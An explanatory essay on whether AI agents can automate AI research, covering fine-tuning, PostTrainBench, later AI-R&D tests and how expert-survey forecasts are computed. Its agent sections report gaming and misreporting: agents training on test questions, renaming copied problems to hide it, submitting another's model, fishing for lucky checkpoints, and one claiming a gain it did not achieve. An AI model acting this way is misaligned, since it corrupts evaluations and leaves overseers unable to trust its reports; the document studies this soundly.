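A language model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Developers set them through training, which *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) divides into three stages. Pre-training gives the model general knowledge and a command of language. Mid-training adds knowledge of a field, such as medicine or code. Post-training produces particular behavior, such as following instructions. A model with only pre-training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

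Fine-tuning usually goes like this:

1. Choose the data, such as a few thousand questions with good answers.
2. Compute the loss, a number that measures how unlikely the model considers the correct answers.
3. Change each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with more examples.
4. Test the model on questions that weren't in the data. If the score hasn't improved enough, change the data or the settings and start again.

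Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a question x whose correct answer consists of the tokens y₁ to y_N, the usual loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the N tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token after seeing the question and the earlier part of the answer. If the model gives a correct token a probability of 0.2, that token contributes −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the contribution falls to 0.51.

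Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, because the training program has to store several extra numbers for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, avoids most of this by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains a matrix B with d rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d or k. The model then uses W + BA in place of W.

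Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, B and A have 32,768 weights each, so LoRA trains 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the number in W. The product BA can change W only in limited ways, but this is often enough to change how a model behaves.

Free software handles the loss and the updates. That leaves the agent to find data, choose settings, fix errors and decide when to stop.

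### How little the task requires

The survey counts any improvement on one benchmark chosen in advance, so a rise from 40.0% to 40.1% would pass. A rise that small could easily be luck. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, a model answers about half of them correctly, and fine-tuning changes which ones it gets right without making it better overall. The new score will still be higher than the old one about 47% of the time. An agent that trains five such versions and reports the best will beat the old score about 80% of the time.

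There are several other ways to raise a score without making a model much more capable:

| Way to raise the score | Check that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Train on the benchmark's own questions | Keep the questions secret, or search the training data for them |
| Teach the model only the expected answer format | Compare it with a base model that has seen a few worked examples |
| Pick an easy benchmark | Have someone else choose the benchmark and the model |
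| Submit a model that someone else has already improved | Compare its weights with those of the original |
| Edit the scoring program | Score the model with a clean copy that the agent can't reach |
| Train many near-identical versions and report the luckiest | Score the chosen version once, on new questions |

Most respondents would probably have considered all of these cheating except the second and third. Teaching the model to answer in the requested format is a borderline case, because it makes the model more useful but may not add to its scientific knowledge.

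The survey also doesn't require the fine-tuned model to stay good at anything else. Lu found that training an assistant on new knowledge made it worse at behavior it had already learned, and a model with this problem could still meet the survey's requirements.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents nearly the same task as the survey's. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks, and ten hours on a single H100, an AI chip that rents for about $3 an hour. It had internet access but no starter code, data, settings or human help. The rules barred training on test questions, changing the scoring program or starting from a different model. A separate language model checked each run for cheating, and any run it flagged received the base model's score.

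In one run, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a base model from Google, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The agent first tested the base model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. It then found a public dataset of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test problems. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, was 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent then trained on 20,000 examples instead. When the new model wouldn't load, the agent found that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it. That version solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained a final version on 30,000 examples, and this one solved 37.3%. The agent's own use of Claude cost $4.62.

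This run meets the survey's conditions, except that the instructions were presumably longer than one sentence, since they included several rules. The agent received no help, someone else chose the benchmark, and the gain was far too large to be luck. The fine-tuning task therefore counts as demonstrated by March 2026 at the latest.

Among the agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average across all the models and benchmarks, 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had post-trained for general use averaged 51.1%. (The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own training had helped less.) Agents were improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged only 9.9%. A few weaker agents did no better than the base models. Qwen3 Max, for instance, often stopped early without producing a usable model.

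Much of the improvement came from answering in the required format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the base models scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often didn't answer in that format. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples, without any training, their overall average rose from 7.5% to 18.1%.

Function calling, in which a model writes a correct command for another program, was the main exception. Worked examples hardly helped the base models with this task, but training by Claude Opus 4.6 raised their average score on it from 1.5% to 75.9%. Without function calling, and with the relative weights of the other six benchmarks unchanged, the models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 average about 19%, the same as untrained models given examples. Rank and colleagues expected that learning the format and following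 instructions would be enough for scores of around 30%. They thought agents would probably need harder methods to go higher, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model.

Agents sometimes beat the developers' own versions on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. But Google was building a model for many purposes, while the agent only had to improve one score. In other runs, the same agent repeatedly trained on this benchmark's test data, apparently because the public copy is labeled "train." The 89% run presumably passed the cheating check, but the check could have missed something.

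All of the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the procedure described above. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. The agents put their effort into finding better data and adjusting the settings, sometimes writing ten versions of the same training program.

### Cheating by agents

Some agents cheated. Among the agents added later in the project, the checks found 23 cases of training on test material or something close to it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so that its model would memorize them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After repeatedly failing to train one model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished version instead.

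Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations (12 in 84 runs). The pattern isn't consistent, though, because the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no violations.

Many runs were clean, so the conclusion that AI can do the survey's task still holds despite these cases. But someone who hands this work to an agent can't trust the score it reports without checking it.

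### Scores since March

The table shows November 2026 results from *TrainExplorer* (2026) for Qwen3-4B, one of the same base models. The table leaves out the seventh benchmark, competition mathematics.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0% | 94% | 47% | 84% |
| School mathematics | 21% | 75% | 52% | 82% |
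| Short programs | 6% | 56% | 29% | 70% |
| Graduate science | 5% | 30% | 28% | 33% |
| Health advice | 0% | 28% | 33% | 30% |
| Creative writing | 0.4% | 14% | 37% | 49% |
| Weighted average, all seven | 4.5% | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had closed 36%, though the 36% is an average over four base models, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Sol's average is also higher than Rank and colleagues thought format alone could explain. Its weakest result was in creative writing, where there is no answer key and another model has to judge the quality.

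Some researchers have raised scores by giving agents more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one system that organizes the search for data as a tree of alternatives and another that divides the work into explicit stages, such as planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself produces many post-training tasks for training agents. By Goodhart's law, high scores will become weaker evidence of general research ability as more agents are trained on such tasks.

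OpenAI has used an agent for post-training internally. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol a short prompt, and it found suitable settings, chose the chips, started the training and checked that it ran correctly. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the recipe already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted it to a smaller model. He estimated that this saved two researchers about two weeks. The task differs slightly from the survey's because Luna isn't an open model, but it is better evidence of practical value than a benchmark score.

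### RE-Bench and what followed

An earlier test, RE-Bench, compared AI agents directly with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. METR released it in November 2024. One problem was to fine-tune the small language model GPT-2 into a useful chatbot. Agents and experts used the same computers. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. People gained more from extra time, which suggested that agents were quick at trying familiar ideas but poor at building on what they had learned.

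METR later included RE-Bench among the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. Those measurements have since become harder to interpret, partly because models cheat. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warns that the result depends heavily on how it treats attempts that involve cheating (METR, 2026). According to R&D World, Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust, but it concluded that Sol doesn't make fully automated AI research possible.

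### The higher rungs

Fine-tuning is the least advanced of the four AI research tasks in the table. The survey covered the first three but not the fourth.

| Task | Survey's 50% date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model to improve one score | 2028 or earlier | Demonstrated |
| Replicate a published study | 2035 | Probably feasible for some papers, but agents given a method have failed to match its results |
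| Carry out a new study and write a publishable paper | 2042 | Two careful tests ended in failure |
| Invent a training method as good as a recent human one | Not asked | The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain |

The order of the last two is debatable. Inventing a training method could be harder than writing a publishable paper, because the method has to work, while a paper can report a negative result. But an agent can use a score to measure its progress on a method, and no such score exists for a research question.

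Kirgis and colleagues tested the third milestone in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results.

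Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. But they know the subject far better than most peer reviewers, whose judgments vary a lot. Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, which used a different test design, supports the same conclusion. It reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 research challenges in which agents had 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success.

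In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested the fourth rung by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

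Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. When the researchers compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and most of that seems to have come from older techniques that Sol copied. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 reported that it had.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, the last trick in the earlier table. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up.

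Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short even with the full text of the paper. A lack of ideas is therefore only part of the problem, since agents also struggled to carry out an idea they were given. This is also the most direct evidence here about replication, although it concerns only one paper.

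The comparison is rather unfair to the agents, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had succeeded. Many human researchers with 3,000 hours of chip time would also fail to find a method as good as SDPO. It would be fairer to give a group of people the same assignment, as METR did with RE-Bench, and compare the agents' results with the typical person's.

### An early sign or routine engineering

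Some people see agents that can fine-tune models as an early sign that AI will greatly speed up AI research. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) argues that AI can already do a major part of the work, mainly writing and checking code, and that this speeds up everyone involved. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such systems. Researchers interviewed earlier for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and most predicted that AI able to pass the existing engineering tests would speed up research significantly.

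METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and interviews, now provides some direct evidence of a speedup. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly, but omitted the restriction to well-defined tasks.

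The estimate is uncertain, partly because Anthropic redacted much of the report. It also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

Others see fine-tuning as routine engineering. The internet is full of instructions and code for it, so an agent can succeed by following a common recipe, as Sol did with Luna. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that tests of this kind cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. Fine-tuning is also a small part of AI research and development. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks that make up this work at a leading company.

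*An apple picking model for AI R&D* illustrates the difference with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In 2024, a human researcher's new training algorithm, Muon, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI has helped set some of the recent records. In a separate task, an AI system wrote a program for a specialized calculation that beat the best human versions by more than 15%. Experts said its strategy was similar to the best people's, "but executed better."

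Routine work can still slow research down, so both views could be right. If AI did a share f of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. If fine-tuning took up 5% of the project, automating it would make the project only about 1.05 times as fast. If engineering took up 60% and AI could do all of it, the project would go 2.5 times as fast, even if the AI never had an original idea.

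This formula could be too pessimistic, since if engineering took little effort, researchers might test many more ideas and need fewer good ones. It could also be too optimistic, because experiments take chips and time no matter who writes the code.

A speedup of 2.5 times would matter a great deal, but it wouldn't by itself mean that AI was improving AI at an ever faster rate. That would require each generation of models to make the next one easier to improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the attempts and concludes that some systems have become better at improving themselves in limited settings, but that nobody has yet shown reliable acceleration.

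Passing the fine-tuning task is weak evidence about whether AI will transform research or only take over the tedious parts, since AI would probably have passed it by now in either case. The rise in PostTrainBench scores is more informative, because it shows agents moving beyond simple fixes within months.

Success on longer projects would be more informative still. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. Both groups said their forecasts would hardly change if AI beat people on RE-Bench, since many already expected that by 2027. When they imagined AI outdoing human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. The agents failed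 both of the projects that Kirgis and colleagues set, which lasted only six days.

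## How answers become a forecast date

The survey's dates for the payment site, the song and the fine-tune come from a calculation that respondents never saw. The researchers removed answers that made no sense, fitted a curve to each person's remaining answers, and averaged the curves. Several of these steps had reasonable alternatives, some of which change the results a lot.

### Three pairs of numbers

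A year-probability pair is a date and the chance that the task will be feasible by then. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probabilities questions). The other half estimated the chance that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed-years questions). For HLMI, the longest period was 40 years instead of 50. Grace and colleagues explain that this began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and that they kept it to make the waves comparable.

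Suppose a respondent gives the payment site a 10% chance within two years, a 50% chance within six and a 90% chance within 15. Someone with the same beliefs who got the fixed-years questions might answer 77%, 97% and 100%. Both sets of answers should give about the same date, but in practice the fixed-years questions produce later dates.

### Removing and correcting answers

A task can't be less likely to be feasible within 20 years than within 10, but 206 people gave probabilities that fell over time. The table shows what Grace and colleagues removed from the 17,793 answers about dates in the 2023 wave.

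| Problem | Answers removed |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | 568 |
| Probabilities fell over time | 555 |
| Probabilities added up to 100, from someone who had also given falling ones | 117 |
| No number for the year | 95 |
| No number for the probability | 21 |

Together these make up about 7.6% of the answers. (Another passage in the same appendix gives somewhat lower counts of people for the two problems with probabilities.)

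Some people probably thought they had to divide 100% among three periods instead of giving the total chance by each date, since their answers add up to 100. If so, removing answers whose percentages fall over time may make the forecast dates slightly too late. Someone who expects a task soon might write 60%, 30% and 10%, which the researchers would remove. Someone who expects it late might write 10%, 30% and 60%, which would usually stay in because it looks valid. The researchers would then read it as a 60% chance within 50 years, when the person meant 100%.

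The researchers also corrected obvious slips, such as changing "2033" to 10 when the question asked for a number of years. They kept answers such as "never" and "infinity" but replaced them with 100 million years. In the 2022 wave, they had instead used the largest number any other respondent gave. Grace and colleagues report that the exact size of the replacement number made no difference to the 2023 results.

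### The gamma distribution

The researchers next fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. Its density, which shows how the probability is spread over time, is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k), for t > 0,

where t is the number of years after the survey. The shape k and the scale θ are the two numbers that the researchers adjust for each person, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The chance that the task is feasible within T years is the area under f between 0 and T.

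A gamma distribution with k = 2 and θ = 3.6 nearly matches the answers of the respondent who said two, six and 15 years. It gives an 11% chance within two years, 50% within six and 92% within 15. It also gives a 40% chance within five years, which is what this person would contribute to the pooled forecast for 2028.

Gamma distributions are a common choice for waiting times. They put no probability on the past, and their long right tail means an event can come much later than expected but not much earlier. When k is a whole number, the distribution describes the wait for the k-th random breakthrough, if breakthroughs arrive every θ years on average. With k = 2 and θ = 3.6, the payment site would need two breakthroughs, each taking 3.6 years on average.

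When k = 1, the gamma distribution is exponential, and the chance that the event happens in the next year stays the same however long one has waited. When k is greater than 1, that chance starts low and rises, as it might for a project that has to pass through several stages.

The gamma distribution fits some beliefs badly. The curve always starts at 0% on the day of the survey, so it can only approximate the view that AI can already do a task. It also eventually approaches 100%, so it doesn't naturally represent the belief that there's a 30% chance AI will never do the task. Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, points out that the earlier analyses never justified the choice of a gamma.

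### What three points can and cannot fix

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can exactly match two of a person's answers but usually not all three. If someone answers 3, 10 and 100 years, a gamma that matches the first two reaches 90% after about 24 years and is practically at 100% by year 100.

The researchers chose the curve that minimized the sum of squared differences between the person's probabilities and the curve's. This method treats a difference between 90% and 99.98% as no worse than one between 50% and 60%, because each is about 10 percentage points. But someone who moves from 90% to 99.98% has gone from thinking failure quite possible to thinking it almost impossible. In one case that Adamczewski found, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He recommends log loss instead, which for each point is

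−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

where p is the person's probability and q is the curve's. Measured by how far it rises above its lowest possible value, log loss penalizes the error at 90% about 26 times as heavily as the one at 50%.

Adamczewski estimates that the original method fitted more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. Yet the pooled forecast hardly changed when he switched to log loss, or when he tried "flexible" curves of his own design, which pass through all three points. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why. Part of the reason is probably that the pooled forecast is an average of probabilities. If 15% of the curves gave 100% in a year when they should have given 90%, the average would be only 1.5 percentage points too high.

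Even a curve that matches all three points involves guesswork between them. This matters for the three milestone tasks because the earliest date in the fixed-years questions was 2033, so about half of the respondents gave no probability for any year near 2028. Suppose one of them answered 75% within 10 years, 94% within 20 and 100% within 50. An exponential curve fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after five years, in 2028. A straight line from 0% to 75% over the first 10 years fits the first answer just as well but reaches 50% only in 2030. The person's answers don't show which is closer to what they believed. Adamczewski's finding that the type of curve hardly matters is only partly reassuring here, because his analysis concentrates on HLMI, FAOL and whole occupations, and respondents expected most of these much later.

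### Pooling three respondents

To see what averaging does, consider three invented respondents whose beliefs follow exponential curves. They give a task a 50% chance of being feasible within two, five and 20 years. For a respondent whose 50% date is m years away, the chance that the task is feasible within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). The pooled forecast is the average of the three curves:

P(t) = 1 − (2^(−t/2) + 2^(−t/5) + 2^(−t/20)) / 3.

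After about 5.1 years, the three probabilities are 83%, 51% and 16%. They average 50%, so this is the pooled 50% date, and it is almost the same as the middle respondent's. The pooled 90% date is about 35 years away. By then the two faster respondents are at least 99% sure that the task is feasible, but the slowest is only 70% sure and accounts for nearly all of the remaining doubt.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
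|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest respondent | 0.3 | 2 | 6.6 |
| Middle respondent | 0.8 | 5 | 16.6 |
| Slowest respondent | 3.0 | 20 | 66.4 |
| Average of the curves | 0.6 | 5.1 | 35 |
| Median of the dates | 0.8 | 5 | 16.6 |
| Average of the dates | 1.4 | 9 | 29.9 |

The median in each column is the middle respondent's date. Averaging the curves gives an earlier 10% date and a much later 90% date than the median does, because the respondent with the earliest forecast raises the early part of the average curve and the one with the latest forecast lowers the late part.

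Now suppose the slowest respondent says "never," which the researchers record as 100 million years. The median of the 50% dates is still five years. The average of the curves reaches 50% after 6.6 years instead of 5.1, but it then levels off at about two thirds and doesn't reach 90% for over 170 million years. The average of the 50% dates becomes 33 million years, which is useless as a forecast.

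This also shows why the exact number used for "never" doesn't matter when averaging curves. The slowest respondent's curve is close to zero after 6.6 years whether their 50% date is a thousand or 100 million years away.

The real data contain answers like this. Adamczewski reports that when people were asked how many years it would take for FAOL to have a 50% chance of happening, the average answer was about 784,000 and the median was 70. About 390 people received that version of the question, so three answers of "never" could produce that average.

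Averaging the curves is reasonable if nobody knows which of the three respondents is best informed. It then makes sense to give each a one-third chance of being right, and the result is exactly the average of their curves. The median ignores how far out the extreme answers are. If the respondent with the latest date changed it from 20 years to 200, the median wouldn't move, even if they had a good reason for the change. But this also protects the median from people who misread the question or didn't take it seriously.

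Other groups do use the median. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The survey's dates are the 50% points of an averaged curve, so the two kinds of date may not be directly comparable, especially when they are early or late.

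### What the published range means

The survey's charts show each milestone as a dot at the year when the pooled forecast reaches 50%, with a line from the year it reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. Grace and colleagues warn that the line represents the uncertainty that respondents expressed, not the uncertainty of the estimate, which is what a margin of error in an opinion poll shows.

For the three invented respondents, the range would run from 1.8 to 14.4 years. If the survey instead had 3,000 respondents, a thousand with each of these views, the average curve and the range would be the same. A larger sample measures researchers' views more accurately, but it doesn't make the researchers any surer about the future.

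The sampling error is much smaller. If people's probabilities for a given year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average of a task's roughly 250 answers has a 95% margin of error of about four points. For HLMI and FAOL, the charts show sampling error as a separate band around the pooled curve. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, although respondents disagreed as widely as before.

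The 25% to 75% range also combines two kinds of uncertainty. It could be wide because every respondent is unsure, or because some are certain a task is close and others are certain it is far away. Adamczewski therefore prefers to show the middle half of the individual curves. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. A band containing 95% of the curves would have covered almost the whole chart.

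### Which choices move the dates

Adamczewski's reanalysis came out in December 2024, along with new code that anyone can run. AI Impacts recommended both in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and plans to use the code for future waves. The old code was a set of files that the analyst had to run by hand, in an order that nobody had written down.

His preferred forecast differs from the published ones in three ways that affect the numbers. It uses flexible curves instead of gamma distributions, takes the median instead of the average, and gives HLMI and FAOL equal weight as two versions of one question.

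| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL date of 2110 comes from Adamczewski's own table. The published paper gives 2116.)

The 50% date of 2073 mostly reflects the decision to combine the two questions. When Adamczewski analyzed HLMI and FAOL separately, his method gave 50% years very similar to the published ones. Combining the questions can't explain the 80% date of 2103, which is earlier than the original 80% date for either question, because averaging the HLMI and FAOL curves would give a date between 2110 and 2843. The type of curve makes little difference, so the earlier date must come mainly from using the median.

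The original 80% date for FAOL is so late because a minority of respondents think full automation is extremely distant or impossible. By 2500 most of the individual curves are close to 100%, but the minority's answers still lower the average. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near 0% and another with probabilities near 100%, so an average of around 50% in those years would be close to hardly any respondent's answer.

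The answers to the fixed-years questions show the effect of pooling without any fitted curves, because everyone gave probabilities for the same dates.

| Chance of reaching the milestone | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
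| FAOL within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

The gap between the mean and the median matters most to someone concerned with early risks. A government preparing for the automation of all jobs within 20 years would see a 12% chance if it averaged the answers and a 2% chance if it used the median.

Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasting researchers recommend. This method converts each person's probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), takes the n-th root of the product of all n people's odds, and converts the result back into a probability. It gives more weight to extreme answers than the ordinary average does. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%.

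The method fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many respondents did. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero. Replacing every answer below some limit, such as 1%, with the limit itself avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the limit. For HLMI and FAOL, Adamczewski found that the ordinary average was roughly what this method gives when answers are limited to between 10% and 90%. He considers those limits too severe, since the fixed-probabilities questions ask about 10% and 90%.

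He has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the average and says he chose it mainly for convenience. Taking the median of the probabilities in each year gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates for each probability, so there is one fewer choice to make. He is much more confident that summaries should give two points on the curve instead of only the 50% date. He suggests saying that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103.

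The method of pooling answers probably has little effect on the 50% dates for the three milestone tasks, since it had little effect on those for HLMI and FAOL. Anyone who quotes a 10% or 90% date for one of these tasks should also report the pooling method.

### People who did not answer

No pooling method can correct for the missing opinions of people who didn't respond, and about 85% of the invited researchers didn't. If respondents gave a task an average 50% chance of being achieved by 2028 and nonrespondents would have averaged 40%, the average for all the invited researchers would be 41.5%.

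In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered common criticisms of it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Most concern its questions about human extinction, but much of the evidence in the FAQ also applies to the dates. Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal or even good for a survey of this kind. A 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26%, but it also suggested that a survey with more than 20,000 invitations should get about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%.

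A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer are like those who don't. The researchers tried to give people reasons to respond that were unrelated to their opinions. Besides the $50 payments, which totaled about $100,000, they announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Reminders seem to help a lot, since in tests during the 2022 wave the response rate was 8% to 9% before them and about 17% after. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," so people couldn't easily tell which questions would come up. However, it included links to past waves and some of the researchers' names, which recipients could have looked up.

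Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened the 2023 survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the most skipped question, about when AI could fully automate the job of AI researcher, got answers from 90%.

The comparison of respondents with non-respondents showed one difference that clearly affects dates. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others. Those who had studied in Asia made up about 39% of the HLMI respondents whose region of study was known, but would have made up about 46% if they had responded at the average rate. Correcting for this would make the HLMI date about 0.8 years earlier (seven percentage points multiplied by 11 years). That is small compared with the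 63 years between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL in Adamczewski's table.

This kind of check works only for traits that researchers can look up, such as where someone works or how often others cite them. It can't show whether people who expect rapid progress are more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to explain why, and only 12 did. Two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, such as not wanting the results to support calls for slower AI progress.

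Grace suggests a better test: offer some people much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ. If the extra money brought in many more respondents and the dates stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the people who usually ignore the survey have similar views. The FAQ doesn't report such a test, but it mentions a fourth wave, from 2024, whose results AI Impacts had not yet published.

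## How wording and the choice of forecasters change the date

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, half of the respondents name a year for each probability and the other half name a probability for each year. The published dates combine the two halves, which hides how far apart they are. In the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 17 years away (2040) for people who named years and 34 years away (2057) for people who named probabilities. Respondents were assigned a format at random, so the two halves should have had similar beliefs.

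This gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. The format doesn't explain that move, since even the 34-year wait is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. But anyone who compares dates from two surveys could easily mistake the effect of format for a difference in opinion.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The gap also shows up in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The table uses the medians Adamczewski lists for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL).

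| Milestone and chance | Median wait when people name a year | Wait to which the median person gives that chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| HLMI, 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| FAOL, 10% | 40 years | 50 years |

The fixed-years questions double the predicted wait for HLMI at both levels, but lengthen it for FAOL by only a quarter at the one level where the medians can be compared directly.

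Nobody has established why this happens. A plausible explanation is that people take the numbers in a question as hints. Someone who sees "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" may assume that these are reasonable time spans. Someone asked when the chance will reach 90% may assume that it will. Both assumptions would shift answers in the direction the survey found. The survey's designers had seen the same pattern in early tests with paid online workers, so it doesn't seem to depend on knowing much about AI.

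*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect from a separate survey, run mostly in late 2019. The survey went to 2,652 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and the analysis used forecasts from 296 of them. People who named years gave shorter waits for human-level machine intelligence. The paper reports the waits as 57% shorter, but its regression coefficient of −0.570 on a logarithmic scale means that they were 57% as long, or about 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues caution that none of the significant results in this analysis would remain significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. The finding is convincing mainly because the much larger 2023 sample shows the same effect.

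### Whether the gap holds for single tasks

The evidence for individual tasks is thinner and less consistent. In the 2016 wave, people asked when a Top 40 song would have a 50% chance gave a median of 10 years, while people asked for the probability within 10 years gave a median of only 27.5%. Patrick Levermore, who graded the 2016 forecasts, compared the two formats for ten tasks, including this one. The probability answers implied later dates for five tasks, the same dates for three, and earlier dates for two, including the Taylor Swift song.

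Ten tasks are too few to show whether the format changes the dates. If it made no difference, at least five of the seven tasks that showed a gap would still have later dates about 23% of the time by chance. The 2016 wave also had only 352 respondents for 32 tasks, so each median is based on few answers. The three ties are weak evidence, because people tend to give round numbers such as 10 years and 50%, and a median can stay at a round number even when many answers change.
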